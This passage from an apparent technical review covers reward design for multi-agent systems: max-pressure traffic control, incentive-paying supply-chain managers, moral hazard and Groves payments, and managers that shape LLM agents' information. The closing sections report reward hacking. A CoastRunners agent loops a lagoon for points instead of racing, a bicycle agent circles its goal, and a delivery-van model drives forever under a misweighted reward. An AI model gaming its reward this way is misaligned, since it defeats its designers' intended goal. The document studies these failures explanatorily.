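In the air traffic and StarCraft cases, designers had to estimate each agent's contribution to the whole. For traffic signals, queueing theory provides a measure that each junction can calculate from the queues around it. If junctions set their signals by this measure, queues provably stay under control across the whole network whenever that is possible. Researchers have since used the same measure to reward learning agents, but the proof does not automatically extend to them.

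### Max-pressure control

*A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) traces max-pressure control to a 1992 method for deciding which links in a radio network should transmit. Pravin Varaiya adapted the method to traffic signals in 2013, and another group had independently done the same in 2012.

A movement is a path through a junction from one road to another, and a phase is a set of movements that have a green light together. At regular intervals, each junction does the following:

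1. For each movement, it takes the number of vehicles waiting and subtracts the queue on the road ahead. If that road has several queues, each counts in proportion to the share of vehicles that usually joins it.
2. It multiplies the result by the movement's saturation flow, which is the rate at which vehicles can pass on green.
3. It adds up these products for each phase. The total is the phase's pressure, and the phase with the highest pressure gets the green light.

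Suppose two movements have the same saturation flow and cannot both have a green light. The first has 10 cars waiting to enter a road with a queue of 9, and the second has 8 cars waiting to enter a road with a queue of 1. A junction rewarded for clearing its longest queue would serve the first, whose cars would join another long queue. Max-pressure control serves the second, because its pressure is 8 − 1 = 7 and the pressure of the first is 10 − 9 = 1.

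### Why queues stay bounded

Demand is feasible if some division of green time would let every movement discharge vehicles faster, on average, than they arrive. Varaiya proved that max-pressure control keeps the long-run average queue bounded for every feasible demand. No controller can keep the queues bounded if demand is too high for any division of green time, so max-pressure control succeeds essentially whenever any controller could. It also needs no forecast of demand.

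The proof follows the sum of the squares of all the queues. Moving one car from a queue of x to a queue of y changes this sum by:

(x − 1)² + (y + 1)² − x² − y² = −2(x − y) + 2

In the example, moving a car on the first movement leaves the sum unchanged, while moving one on the second lowers it by 12. Pressure is thus a measure of how much a green light reduces the sum of squares. The rest of the argument has three steps:

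1. Every movement belongs to exactly one junction, so the total pressure served in the network is the sum of what each junction serves. Each junction can maximise its own part without consulting the others.
2. If demand is feasible, some fixed division of green time serves every movement slightly faster than vehicles arrive. When queues are long, that division would lower the sum of squares on average.
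3. Max-pressure control picks the phases with the most pressure at every step, so it does at least as well, apart from a bounded error.

*C-MP* (2024), which proves the same property for a version that also considers vehicle speeds, writes the condition as:

E[ |X(t+1)|² − |X(t)|² given X(t) ] ≤ k − ε|X(t)|

Here |X(t)|² is the sum of squares at time t, k is a constant that covers random arrivals and small terms such as the +2 above, and ε is positive and depends on the spare capacity. Whenever |X(t)| exceeds k/ε, the sum of squares falls on average. Adding the inequality over many steps shows that the long-run average of |X(t)| is at most k/ε. This bound may be very large if demand is close to capacity, because ε is then small.

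In effect, the sum of squared queue lengths is the system measure G, and pressure is roughly a junction's contribution to reducing it at the next step, which is close to what a difference reward would give. But the sum of squares differs from total travel time. One queue of ten cars scores 100 and ten queues of one car score 10, although in both cases the ten cars together wait ten seconds every second.

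### The assumptions, and what happens when a road is full

Al Asif and colleagues list the main assumptions behind the theorem:

- Roads have unlimited room for queues.
- Vehicles join the next queue immediately, with no travel time in between.
- Each turning movement has a separate queue, although many real lanes serve several movements.
- The share of vehicles making each turn is fixed and does not depend on the signals.

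The basic model also ignores the seconds lost whenever the lights change.

The assumption of unlimited room fails when a queue spills back into the junction behind it. Suppose 30 cars wait on a long road with room for 100, and the short road ahead is full with 20 cars. The pressure is 30 − 20 = 10, so the movement may get a green light even though no car can move. Dividing each queue by its road's capacity solves this by making the pressure negative (0.3 − 1 = −0.7). *CityLight* (2024) similarly adjusts for road length, because with plain counts longer roads may keep getting the green light while vehicles on other roads are trapped.

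In light traffic, dividing by capacity can give small roads more green time than they need, because one car on a road with room for 10 counts ten times as much as one on a road with room for 100. *Position weighted backpressure intersection control for urban networks* (2018) gives more weight to vehicles near the junction, whether they are about to leave the incoming road or are blocking the entrance to the road ahead. According to Al Asif and colleagues, the paper's stability proof allows for limited room on roads inside the network but assumes unlimited room on the roads where vehicles enter the network.

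In their own simulation of 64 junctions, this position-weighted version had the lowest average delay of the six versions in most tests, though it also needed the most data. The researchers had added a rule to all six against sending vehicles into a full road. They warn against reading the results as a general ranking, partly because the best interval between decisions differed greatly across versions.

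Signals that respond to traffic no further than one road ahead can also keep sending vehicles towards a district that is already congested. One 2024 remedy lowers the pressure of every movement into the district once the district's traffic density passes a critical level.

Drivers may also change their routes in response to the signals. Smith and Mounce found in 2024 that, in a theoretical network with two junctions, subtracting the queue ahead increased delays at one junction without reducing them at the other. This result may not hold in larger networks, but it shows that the assumption of fixed turns matters.

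### Queue length and hand-mixed rewards

Max-pressure control uses only the current queues, so an agent that learns the later effects of its actions could do better. Ideally, the agent's designers would reward it for shorter travel times. But a trip's travel time is known only when the trip ends and depends on many signals, so they usually reward something that can be measured immediately at the junction.

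Queue length is a sound choice for a single junction. Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, start from the fact that a car waiting for one second adds one to the queue during that second. Queues of 3, 2 and 1 over three seconds therefore mean six seconds of waiting in total. For a fixed group of N cars:

average travel time = (sum of queue lengths over all seconds) ÷ N + driving time on an empty road

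The second term is constant, so reducing the total of the queues reduces travel time. The proof assumes a discount factor of 1 and covers only one junction. In a network, a junction can shorten its own queues by lengthening its neighbour's, as depot A did to depot B.

Many designers instead reward a weighted sum of several measures. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) describes a 2024 reward that combines throughput, queue length, delay, waiting time, a penalty for changing phase and another for serving minor streets. Zheng and colleagues found that different mixes of just queue length and waiting time gave very different travel times, even though both are correlated with travel time. *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (2019) warns that there is no principled way to choose the weights and that minor changes in them can have dramatic effects.

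One likely reason is that a signal chooses between only a few phases, so a small change in the weights can reverse its choice. Suppose a green light for the main road would remove six cars from the queue and cut waiting by one minute, while one for the side road would remove two cars and cut waiting by five minutes. If each car has weight 1 and each minute has weight w, the main road scores 6 + w and the side road 2 + 5w. With w = 0.9, the main road scores higher, 6.9 to 6.5, but with w = 1.1 the side road does, 7.5 to 7.1. The change in weight would reverse the signal's choice every time this situation recurs, which would also change the traffic at the next junction.

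The stated weights may not even be the real ones. *Adaptive traffic signal control optimization using a novel road partition* (2026) uses this reward:

r = −0.7 × waiting + 0.2 × speed − 0.1 × fuel

The reward formula first divides each measure by a typical maximum. The paper's text gives these maximums as 15 metres per second for speed and 50 millilitres for fuel, but the formula uses 20 and 100. These larger divisors reduce the effective weight of speed by a quarter and that of fuel by half. The formula also caps the waiting penalty at 200 seconds, so waiting beyond that does not directly reduce the agent's reward.

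### PressLight

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *PressLight*, replaced these mixtures with a reward based on pressure:

rᵢ = −Σ | x(l)/x_max(l) − x(m)/x_max(m) |

The sum runs over all movements through junction i. Here x(l) is the number of vehicles on the incoming lane, x(m) is the number on the outgoing lane, and x_max is the most vehicles a lane can hold.

If the lanes have equal capacity and we leave out the division, the total pressure in the example at the start of this section is 1 + 7 = 8. Moving one car on the first movement changes its queues to 9 and 10, so the total stays at 8. Moving one car on the second changes its queues to 7 and 2, so the total falls to 6. The reward therefore favours the second movement, as max-pressure control does.

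Not every reward called "pressure" does this. *Toward A Thousand Lights* introduced MPLight, a method for networks of more than a thousand signals. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) gives MPLight's reward as minus the difference between the total queues entering and leaving the junction. In the example, this difference is 18 − 10 = 8, and moving one car on either movement reduces it to 17 − 11 = 6. Both movements therefore give the same immediate reward, and the agent can learn to prefer the second movement only from what happens later.

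PressLight's reward is flawed in a different way, because it reaches its maximum of zero when all the lanes are equally full, whether they are empty or jammed. If the lane ahead is half full and the lane behind is one-fifth full, letting more cars queue in the lane behind would increase the reward. These cases show that maximising the reward is not equivalent to minimising travel time in general, although Wei and colleagues argue that it is. Al Asif and colleagues point out that learned controllers do not automatically have max-pressure control's guarantee, since they may not choose the phase with the highest pressure.

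The reward nevertheless worked well in simulations. Wei and colleagues tested it on invented traffic along a road with six junctions and on recorded traffic from roads in China and the United States. The table gives some of the average travel times in seconds, including those for IntelliLight, an earlier learning method whose reward combines several measures using weights chosen by hand.

| Method | Heavy steady traffic | Heavy traffic with a peak | Qingdao Road, Jinan | Beaver Avenue, State College | Eighth Avenue, New York |
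|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed timing | 325 | 246 | 317 | 336 | 433 |
| Max-pressure control | 262 | 226 | 567 | 223 | 413 |
| IntelliLight | 233 | 258 | 58 | 339 | 471 |
| PressLight | 160 | 185 | 55 | 92 | 223 |

PressLight also received more observations than IntelliLight, including the queues on the roads ahead. With the same observations, replacing IntelliLight's reward with pressure reduced travel time from 200 to 160 seconds in heavy steady traffic, but only from 196 to 185 seconds in traffic with a peak. In the traffic with a peak, most of PressLight's advantage came from its extra observations.

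Max-pressure control did far worse than fixed timing on Qingdao Road. Wei and colleagues attribute the poor results of conventional methods to changing traffic, but they do not investigate this road separately. Spillback or time lost when the signals change phase might also explain max-pressure's poor result there.

The agents sometimes coordinated without any reward for doing so. In steady one-way traffic, with junctions 300 metres apart and cars travelling at 10 metres per second, each signal should turn green 30 seconds after the one before. PressLight's agents learned this pattern and did as well as the known optimal timing.

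### Recent comparisons and field tests

*LightSim* (2026) compared agents that differed only in their training reward and scored them all on queues, where a score closer to zero is better. The agent trained on pressure scored −16,762, the one trained on queues −25,099 and the one trained on throughput −41,435. A perfect learner could not do better on queues by training on something else, so the pressure reward was probably easier to learn from, unless the gap was due to chance. Throughput is a weak signal because a junction that delays every car by two minutes can still let through as many cars per hour as one that delays nobody.

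Other methods keep the max-pressure rule and learn only parts of it. One from 2022 learns how strongly to weight vehicles and when to change phase. It cut total delay by about 44 per cent compared with position-weighted control, while the same design without learning cut it by about 10 per cent. Neither version has a stability proof, but Al Asif and colleagues also describe a 2026 method that learns how to combine several kinds of pressure and keeps the stability guarantee.

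Using a good local rule at every junction can reduce total travel time less than using it at only some of them. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) simulated 33 real junctions and found that a delay-based version of max-pressure control reduced total travel time by 8.2 per cent when every junction used it. The reduction was 10.4 per cent when only eight well-chosen junctions used it and the rest had fixed timing. This does not contradict the theorem, which does not guarantee minimum travel time.

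Field tests have been few and small. A version based on travel times cut travel times by about 4 per cent at one junction in Jerusalem, compared with fixed timing. A related method, tested at seven junctions in India and Indonesia, reduced delay by 12 to 30 per cent on the approaches that improved most, but it ignored the queues ahead. In 2025, Zoabi and Haddad reported shorter queues at a T-junction in Nesher, Israel, than with the existing controller, which already responded to traffic. All three tests used fixed formulas, so they give no direct evidence about learning agents.

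### What bounded queues leave out

A driver can wait a very long time even in a bounded queue. Suppose the pressure on a main road stays at six, and one car arrives on a side road every five minutes. With equal saturation flows and an empty road ahead, the side road gets a green light only when its seventh car arrives. By then the first driver has waited half an hour, although the side road's queue never exceeds seven cars.

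Some versions prevent this by running the phases in a fixed order with a minimum green time for each. Al Asif and colleagues report that this approach usually increases average delay. A 2022 compromise lets the junction choose phases freely but limits how long any phase can go without a green light. In simulations, it caused less delay than a fixed order and avoided the longest waits on quiet roads.

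The original measure does not include pedestrians. One reward in *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control* (2020) adds the pedestrian queues to the vehicle queues. A 2024 controller, Ped-MP, instead opens a crossing once people have waited for a set time. In simulations, a shorter waiting limit greatly reduced pedestrian delay but let fewer vehicles through. Another method includes pedestrians in the pressure but gives them a lower weight, because a crossing can serve many people at once and would otherwise be chosen too often. The designers have to choose that weight, as they would in a hand-mixed reward.

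Emissions raise a similar problem. Green-Pressure, a 2025 controller, gives lorries and buses more weight than cars because they pollute more when they stop and wait. In simulations it reduced both emissions and total travel time compared with the unweighted version. But its designers noted that, over the long term, faster journeys for the most polluting vehicles could encourage people to use them.

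## Supply chains: constituents with owners and goals of their own

The factories in a supply chain usually belong to different companies, and each company decides what its own factory should maximise, whereas a city owns its traffic signals and can choose the reward for each one. As in most systems of systems, anyone who wants to improve the whole chain can add to the factories' rewards, for example with a payment, or change the conditions in which the factories work, but cannot replace the rewards.

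### Three factories and a cheap supplier

*Managing multiple agents by automatically adjusting incentives* (Akatsuka, Teramoto and Courville, 2024) simulates a supply chain of two suppliers, three factories and three retailers. Each retailer orders between 50 and 150 items a week, always from the same factory. A learning agent in each factory decides how many parts to buy from each supplier. One supplier charges 2 per part but can make only 100 parts a day, while the other charges 5 and can make 450. If all the factories use the cheaper supplier, parts and finished items arrive late.

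Each factory's reward for the week is:

rᵢ = 0.5 × own profit score + 0.5 × punctuality score

The profit score runs from roughly 0 to 1. All three factories get the same punctuality score, which is 1 if the chain as a whole ships at least 80 per cent of its orders on the earliest possible day and 0 otherwise.

Half of the reward is therefore a team reward already, but the factories can still get stuck. At the published prices, moving 50 parts to the expensive supplier costs a factory 150 a week, which lowers its reward by 0.25. Meeting the punctuality target raises every factory's reward by 0.5. Suppose, for illustration, that the chain meets the target only if at least two factories move 50 parts each:

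| Other factories that have switched | Change in a factory's reward if it switches too |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 | +0.25 |
| 2 | −0.25 |

When all three use the cheap supplier, none of them gains by switching alone, and once two have switched, the third does better by staying with the cheap supplier and leaving the expense to them.

### A manager that pays

Akatsuka and colleagues added a fourth learning agent, the manager. Each week it sets a rate between 0 and 1 for each factory and each supplier. The factory sees its rates and later receives an incentive equal to the rate times the number of parts it ordered. The manager learns to maximise:

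J = Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ (rᵢ − pᵢ)

Here rᵢ is factory i's own reward in week t, pᵢ is the incentive the manager pays it, and γ is the discount factor. The manager therefore benefits when the factories do well and pays for the incentives. The researchers have in mind an independent organisation that profits from the factories' success and can pass some of the profit back to them.

The baseline was the same three factories with the same learning algorithm and no manager. The researchers trained each version ten times, for 500 simulated years, and averaged the last 25 years:

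| Weekly average per factory | No manager | With manager | Reported gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Factories' reward before incentives | 0.505 | 0.617 | 22.2% |
| Factories' reward including incentives | 0.505 | 0.625 | 23.8% |
| Manager's reward (before incentives, minus their cost) | 0.505 | 0.610 | 20.1% |

(The rounded averages in the last row give 20.8 per cent.) The three gains are one result, since the rows differ only in how they count the incentives. The gain is large compared with the variation between runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper's conclusion calls it an increase in total profit, but its graphs show that the profit score fell. The factories bought more from the expensive supplier, and under the chosen weights, the rise in punctuality more than offset the lower profit score. An owner who gives punctuality less weight than the formula does could be worse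 off.

By the end, the incentives were also very small. Judging by the table, they averaged about 0.0075 per factory per week, enough to cover the extra cost of only one or two parts from the expensive supplier. The factories must have been buying there mainly for the punctuality score, which was in their rewards from the start. In the example above, once two factories have switched, neither gains by switching back, so they need no further payment to stay. The manager probably helped most early in training, when it paid more and could push the factories out of the arrangement they were stuck in. A fixed subsidy for the expensive supplier's parts might have done the same, but the study did not test one.

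### Moral hazard in teams

Nobody in the baseline wanted the chain to be late. The economist Bengt Holmström explained in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) why members who share a result tend to put too little effort into it. Moral hazard is the temptation to put in less effort when others bear part of the cost and cannot observe the effort.

Suppose five agents each choose an effort e, which adds e to the team's output and costs the agent e²/2. The surplus, which is the output minus everyone's costs, is highest when each agent chooses e = 1, where the marginal cost of effort (e) equals its marginal output (1). The surplus is then 5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5.

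If the agents split the output equally, each keeps a fifth of what it adds, so each maximises e/5 − e²/2 by choosing e = 0.2. The surplus is 5 × (0.2 − 0.02) = 0.9, little more than a third of the maximum possible.

An agent will choose e = 1 only if its pay rises by a full unit for each unit it adds. Paying every agent the whole output would achieve this, but the output is 5 and the total pay would be 25. No smooth way of dividing the output can avoid the problem, because the shares must add up to the output at every level, as Border states in *Moral hazard in teams*. If output rises by one unit, the five shares together can rise by only one, but they would have to rise by five for every agent to choose e = 1.

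The team rewards in the earlier cases did not have this problem. OpenAI could give all five heroes the full value of a win because a training reward is only a number, but a company that owns a factory wants money, which someone has to supply.

### An outside party

Holmström's solution is a party outside the team that can pay out more or less than the team produces. He suggested that this gives firms with partly separate owners an advantage over partnerships whose members divide everything among themselves. Two such schemes work in the example:

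| Scheme | Effort | Output | Total pay | Surplus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal shares | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Everyone receives the whole output | 1 | 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Everyone receives the whole output and pays a fee of 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Everyone receives a bonus of 1 if output reaches 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |

The fee does not depend on effort, so it leaves the incentive unchanged. If any agent slackens even slightly, every agent loses the bonus and the outside party keeps the output. A team without an outside party could not carry out this threat, because after a bad week its members would prefer to share what they had produced.

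Everyone doing nothing is also an equilibrium under this bonus, because if the other four agents do nothing, the fifth would have to produce all 5 units at a cost of 12.5 to earn a bonus of 1. The harsh penalty also fails when it is uncertain how effort turns into results, as VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* explains. Suppose luck makes output vary with a standard deviation of 1, and average output exactly meets the target when every agent's effort is 1. Every agent would then slacken, because cutting effort to 0.9 saves an agent 0.095 and lowers its chance of the bonus by only about four percentage points, worth 0.04.

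The supply chain's punctuality score is a group bonus of this kind. Its target is 80 per cent, and demand is random. Both weaknesses could explain why the score alone did not change the factories' behaviour.

The outside party may also have the wrong incentives. Under the fee scheme, it receives the output X and pays out 5X − 20, so it keeps 20 − 4X. This amount is zero when X = 5 and rises as output falls. If an agent cuts its effort from 1 to 0.9, it loses only 0.005 overall, but the outside party gains 0.4 and could easily bribe the agent to make the cut. The manager in the supply chain has no such motive because its reward rises with the factories' rewards.

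Independent owners can also refuse to take part. Under the fee scheme, bad luck that lowers output by 1 lowers every agent's pay by 1, compared with 0.2 under equal shares. Rasmusen's *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (1987) shows that schemes like Holmström's do not generally produce the best effort when agents dislike risk. It proposes a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one of the agents when output is low and needs no outside money, though few companies seem likely to sign it. *Flexible and Intelligent Learning Architectures for SoS (FILA-SoS) Volume 15* (2015), from SERC, an American systems engineering research centre, warns that payment for outcomes alone may not attract constituent systems. Its contracts therefore have to give each system a reason to join as well as to work hard.

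Competition between teams can replace the outside party. In *A New Solution for the Moral Hazard Problem in Team Production*, the team that contributes least pays the team that contributes most, in proportion to the difference. Suppose two teams of five each share their output equally, and the weaker team pays the stronger 4 for each unit of difference. An agent that adds one unit receives 0.2 as its share of the output and 0.8 as its share of the transfer, for a total of 1. The payments balance, and e = 1 is best whatever anyone else does. In an experiment with people, a scheme like this raised contributions almost to the best level. But a team with older machines might have to pay every week, and its owner might prefer to leave.

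### Groves payments

Owners may also know things that the centre does not. The supply chain manager could see everything the factories observed, as well as their latest orders, but real companies rarely give a competitor's business partner that much information. In the early 1970s, the economist Theodore Groves devised payments that make it worthwhile for members to report such information truthfully. Each member receives the value that its reported information creates for all the others, plus or minus an amount that its own report cannot affect.

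For example, the cheap supplier has one batch of parts left. The batch is worth 150 to factory A and 100 to factory B, and only they know this. The manager asks both factories what the batch is worth to them, gives it to the one that reports the higher value, and charges that factory the value the other one reported. If both answer truthfully, A wins, pays 100 and gains 50. Neither factory gains by lying. If A claimed 200, it would still pay 100. If B claimed 160, it would win but pay 150 for a batch worth 100 to it.

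A's gain of 50 is its difference reward, since the chain gets 150 from the batch with A and would get 100 without it. Groves payments of this type therefore pay each owner in money the difference reward that the NASA group gave its agents as a number, and the centre doesn't need to know the owners' values beforehand.

As in Holmström's model, the leftover money is a problem. The manager is left with 100, and returning it to the factories can give them a reason to lie. If the manager split it equally, B would receive 50 for reporting the truth but 70 for claiming 140. The two factories could also agree that B will report zero, so that A gets the batch for nothing and shares the saving with B.

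### Paying for one task out of two

An incentive can also fail by improving what it measures at the expense of other work. Holmström's slides for his 2016 Nobel lecture in economics, *Pay for Performance and Beyond*, list two difficulties in paying someone to act on another's behalf: their preferences differ, and the payer measures performance imperfectly. Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied the two together in 1991. According to Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm*, they found that a bonus on one task draws effort away from another that is harder to measure. For example, a teacher paid for test scores may spend less time mentoring.

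Suppose a factory has ten hours of staff time a week to divide between packing orders and inspecting them for faults. The value to the chain is the hours of packing times the hours of inspection, since an item that arrives on time but doesn't work is worth little. On a fixed payment, the factory manager has no reason to favour either task and divides the time equally, for a value of 5 × 5 = 25. The chain then offers a small bonus for each hour of packing, which is easy to measure. The manager assigns all ten hours to packing, and the value falls to 10 × 0 = 0.

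Any bonus, however small, breaks the tie, so Holmström and Milgrom concluded that weak incentives, or none, can be better than strong ones. Another remedy is to split the job, paying packers a bonus and inspectors a fixed salary. In a supply chain, the centre could pay one company for punctual delivery and pay an independent inspector a flat fee.

Akatsuka and colleagues' manager pays factories to order parts, which is easy to measure but only a step towards punctual delivery. If the incentive for an expensive part exceeded its price of 5 plus the storage charge of 1, a factory could profit by ordering parts it did not need and storing them. The final incentives were far too small for that, and the manager would lose by offering one that high. But it would have to learn this from experience, and would pay out real money while learning.

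### Managers that do not pay

In *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), the text of the same lecture, Holmström describes how his work moved from pay for performance to the many other instruments firms use. Qiliang Chen, Babak Heydari and their colleagues have studied several such instruments for systems of systems. In their studies, members make their own decisions, and a learned manager changes the resources, connections or information available to them.

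In their first framework, the members learned basic skills, the researchers froze the resulting policies, and the manager then learned which resources to provide and when. The manager could only let everyone communicate or no one. *Resource Governance in Networked Systems via Integrated Variational Autoencoders and Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Heydari, 2024) let it choose any network of links, balancing performance against the cost of communication. Twenty members have 190 possible links, so there are 2¹⁹⁰ possible networks, far too many to try. The researchers trained a neural network to represent each set of links as a short list of numbers, and the manager chose those numbers instead of the links themselves.

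A manager with less authority can fail completely. In Chen and Heydari's *Adaptive Network Intervention for Complex Systems* (2024), the manager could add or remove one link per round. Linked agents played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. After each round, an agent might copy a neighbour with a higher score. When agents copied with probability 0.5, the manager cut links between cooperators and defectors, and 10 of 13 cooperators kept cooperating in the run the paper illustrates. When agents always copied, cooperators became defectors faster than the manager could separate them from defectors, and none were left by the middle of the run.

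Information was a more powerful tool in *Instigating Cooperation among LLM Agents using Adaptive Information Modulation* (Chen, Ilami and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2026 as *Adaptive Information Modulation*). Twenty agents, all run by the language model Llama 3 70B, formed a random network in which each pair had a one-in-four chance of being linked. Linked agents played the prisoner's dilemma for 20 rounds. Two cooperators received 3 points each, and two defectors received 1 each. If only one defected, it received 5 and the other received nothing. Each agent was told to score as many points as possible, but not what the game was called.

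After the first round, every agent could see what it and its partner had done last time. The manager decided, for each agent in each round, whether to add one of two longer records: how often the agent and its partner had cooperated in the past, or how often the agent and all its neighbours had. The manager's reward was the total of everyone's points. The researchers compared it with three fixed policies, over ten runs each:

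| Information given to the agents | Cooperation, all rounds | Cooperation, last round | Points per pair, last round |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chosen by the manager | 88% | 100% | 6.00 |
| Last moves and neighbours' record | 76% | 88% | 5.58 |
| Last moves only | 62% | 80% | 5.28 |
| Last moves and partner's record | 11% | 4% | 2.16 |

Tests of single agents help to explain these results. An agent that saw only the last moves always cooperated after mutual cooperation and always defected if just one of the two had defected. After mutual defection it cooperated about half the time, so a pair had roughly a one-in-four chance of returning to mutual cooperation, where it then stayed. Agents that had just defected against each other always cooperated if they learned from a record that they and their neighbours had often cooperated, but agents that had just cooperated always defected if they learned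 that cooperation had been rare. The manager could therefore do well by revealing records of frequent cooperation and hiding records of rare cooperation.

The effect is large, but it may depend on this model and wording. Adding one sentence that asked the agent to act as if it were taking part changed its first move from always defecting to cooperating half the time. Agents also responded erratically to exact percentages, so the researchers replaced them with "rarely", "sometimes" and "often". Çetinkaya and colleagues point out that this whole line of research uses abstract environments, such as grid worlds and random networks, and does not connect governance to the outcome of a mission.

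*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a more practical manager, a language model with seven billion parameters that learns to direct other models. The team does better on difficult reasoning tests than any of its members alone. According to a poster by Sakana AI, the manager chooses which models take part, what each does and which ones communicate with each other, and its reward depends on the final answer. But the models it directs have no competing goals, so it is closer to the firefighting coordinator than to a manager of independent companies.

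### Members that learn to exploit the manager

Akatsuka and colleagues warn that their factories are naive learners, and that real ones might try to exploit the manager. If the manager keeps adjusting its incentives to the factories' behaviour, a factory can learn to refuse offers until they rise. Suppose switching suppliers costs a factory 30 a week and the manager offers 35. If the factory refuses for four weeks and the manager responds by raising the offer to 50, the factory gives up 20 in total but gains an extra 15 in each of the remaining 48 weeks of the year, or 720.

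If the manager committed to a fixed offer for the year, factories would have no motive to hold out, but the manager could no longer adapt to changes in demand. The manager could instead base its offer to each factory only on what the other factories do, much as a Groves payment includes an amount that the member cannot affect. A factory would then gain nothing by holding out unless the factories colluded.

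Members can also respond to a manager that controls information. An agent that realises the manager hides bad records should treat a missing record as a bad sign, and it might also ask its neighbours directly. The language models in the experiment could not ask their neighbours, but companies in a supply chain talk to one another all the time.

### When the manager's own measure is wrong

Even if every member responds as intended, the manager may be improving the wrong thing. The supply chain's punctuality score depends only on whether at least 80 per cent of orders are on time, so 80 per cent scores the same as 100, and 79 per cent the same as none. With 100 orders a week from each of the three retailers, 60 can be late without lowering the score, even if all 60 are at the same retailer every week. An order that misses the first possible day also counts the same whether it is one day late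 or ten.

The problem is stranger in the experiment with links, because every link lowers the total under the published scores. Two cooperators lose 0.5 each when they interact, two defectors lose 3 each, and a cooperator who meets a defector loses 4 while the defector loses nothing. The highest possible total is therefore zero, with no links at all. Only the researchers' rule against disconnecting any part of the network kept the manager from reaching it. Yet in one setting the manager built a dense core of cooperators, which is hard to reconcile with these scores, so they may be misprinted. If they are correct, the measure favours a system whose members hardly interact.

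The sum of the members' rewards also leaves out everyone who isn't a member. Two companies that sell the same part are in a prisoner's dilemma when they set prices. They both earn more if they cooperate as a cartel and keep prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the other. A manager rewarded for their combined profit would learn to keep prices high, and its reward would not include the customers' losses.

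## The boat race: rewarding progress instead of the result

The results of a large system often arrive late, so many designers reward steps along the way, as OpenAI did when it rewarded its Dota 2 agents for gaining gold. An agent may then learn to repeat the rewarded steps without ever reaching the result.

### The boat that did not finish

The best-known example involves a single agent. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and the agent's reward was this score.

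The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets, timing each circuit to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it still scored 20 per cent more than human players on average, and more than a boat could earn by completing the course normally.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the course has 40 targets and takes two minutes to complete, while the three targets in the lagoon reappear every eight seconds. In two minutes, a boat in the lagoon can make 15 circuits and hit 45 targets. It can also carry on after the other boats have finished and stopped scoring.

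OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The score was both the system measure G and the agent's reward, so the only error was the mismatch between G and the intended goal. Judged by score alone, this agent would have ranked above the human players.

A similar failure occurred in 1998, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) reports that the agent received a reward for moving closer to the goal and learned to circle it at varying distances without ever arriving.

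### Three states are enough

Marklund and colleagues distinguish terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which are means to something else. They built a small example in which a slight confusion of the two leads to the worst possible behaviour. It has three states, and in each the agent can either move or stay:

| State | Reward per step | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
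|---|---:|---|---|
| Common | 0 | Reaches the instrumental state with probability ε, otherwise remains | Remains |
| Instrumental | −1 | Reaches the terminal state | Remains |
| Terminal | M | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

We can think of the agent as a delivery van. It waits for an order in the common state, drives and uses fuel in the instrumental state, and delivers the parcel in the terminal state. ε is small because orders are rare, and M is large because deliveries are valuable.

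The best policy is always to move. The van then waits 1/ε steps on average, drives for one step and delivers in the next. A full trip takes 1/ε + 2 steps and earns M − 1, so the optimal average reward per step is:

(M − 1) / (1/ε + 2) = ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a trip takes 102 steps and the average is 0.97. The worst possible average is −1, which the van gets if it starts driving and never delivers.

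Suppose the designers want to encourage driving and set the reward for it at M/20, or 5, instead of −1. The other two rewards stay correct. A van that keeps driving earns 5 per step, while one that makes full trips earns (100 + 5)/102 = 1.03. The best policy under the new reward is therefore to drive for ever, which earns an average of −1 per step under the correct reward.

In general, if the reward for driving is h, endless driving is best whenever h > εM/(1 + ε). With these figures the threshold is 0.99, about one per cent of the reward for a delivery. If h were below that, say 0.5, the reward would still be wrong, but it would do no harm because full trips would remain the best policy.

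The example is so sensitive because the van can drive indefinitely but cannot deliver often, since it has another long wait after each delivery. Similarly, a boat in a race can finish only once but can return to the lagoon as often as the targets reappear.

### When people's choices supply the reward

A careful designer might avoid rewarding a van merely for driving, but Marklund and colleagues show that the same error can arise when a program learns the reward from people's choices.

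The value of a state, V, is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onwards, measured against the long-run average. Driving has a reward of −1 but a high value, because a delivery comes next. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward r̂ conflates reward and value if, apart from its scale and a constant, it is a mixture of the two:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

Here r is the true reward and β is the degree of conflation, with 0 < β ≤ 1. They prove that, for any fixed minimum β, endless driving becomes the best policy under r̂ if M is large enough and ε is small enough. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, their formulas imply that a β of just over 2 per cent is enough.

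In the common method of reward learning, which dates from 2017, people watch two short clips of an agent's behaviour and choose the better one. A program then looks for the reward function that best explains their choices, assuming that people add up the rewards within each clip. But people also consider what is likely to happen after the clip ends. Someone may prefer a clip of a van on the road to one of a van in the yard because they expect the van on the road to make a delivery.

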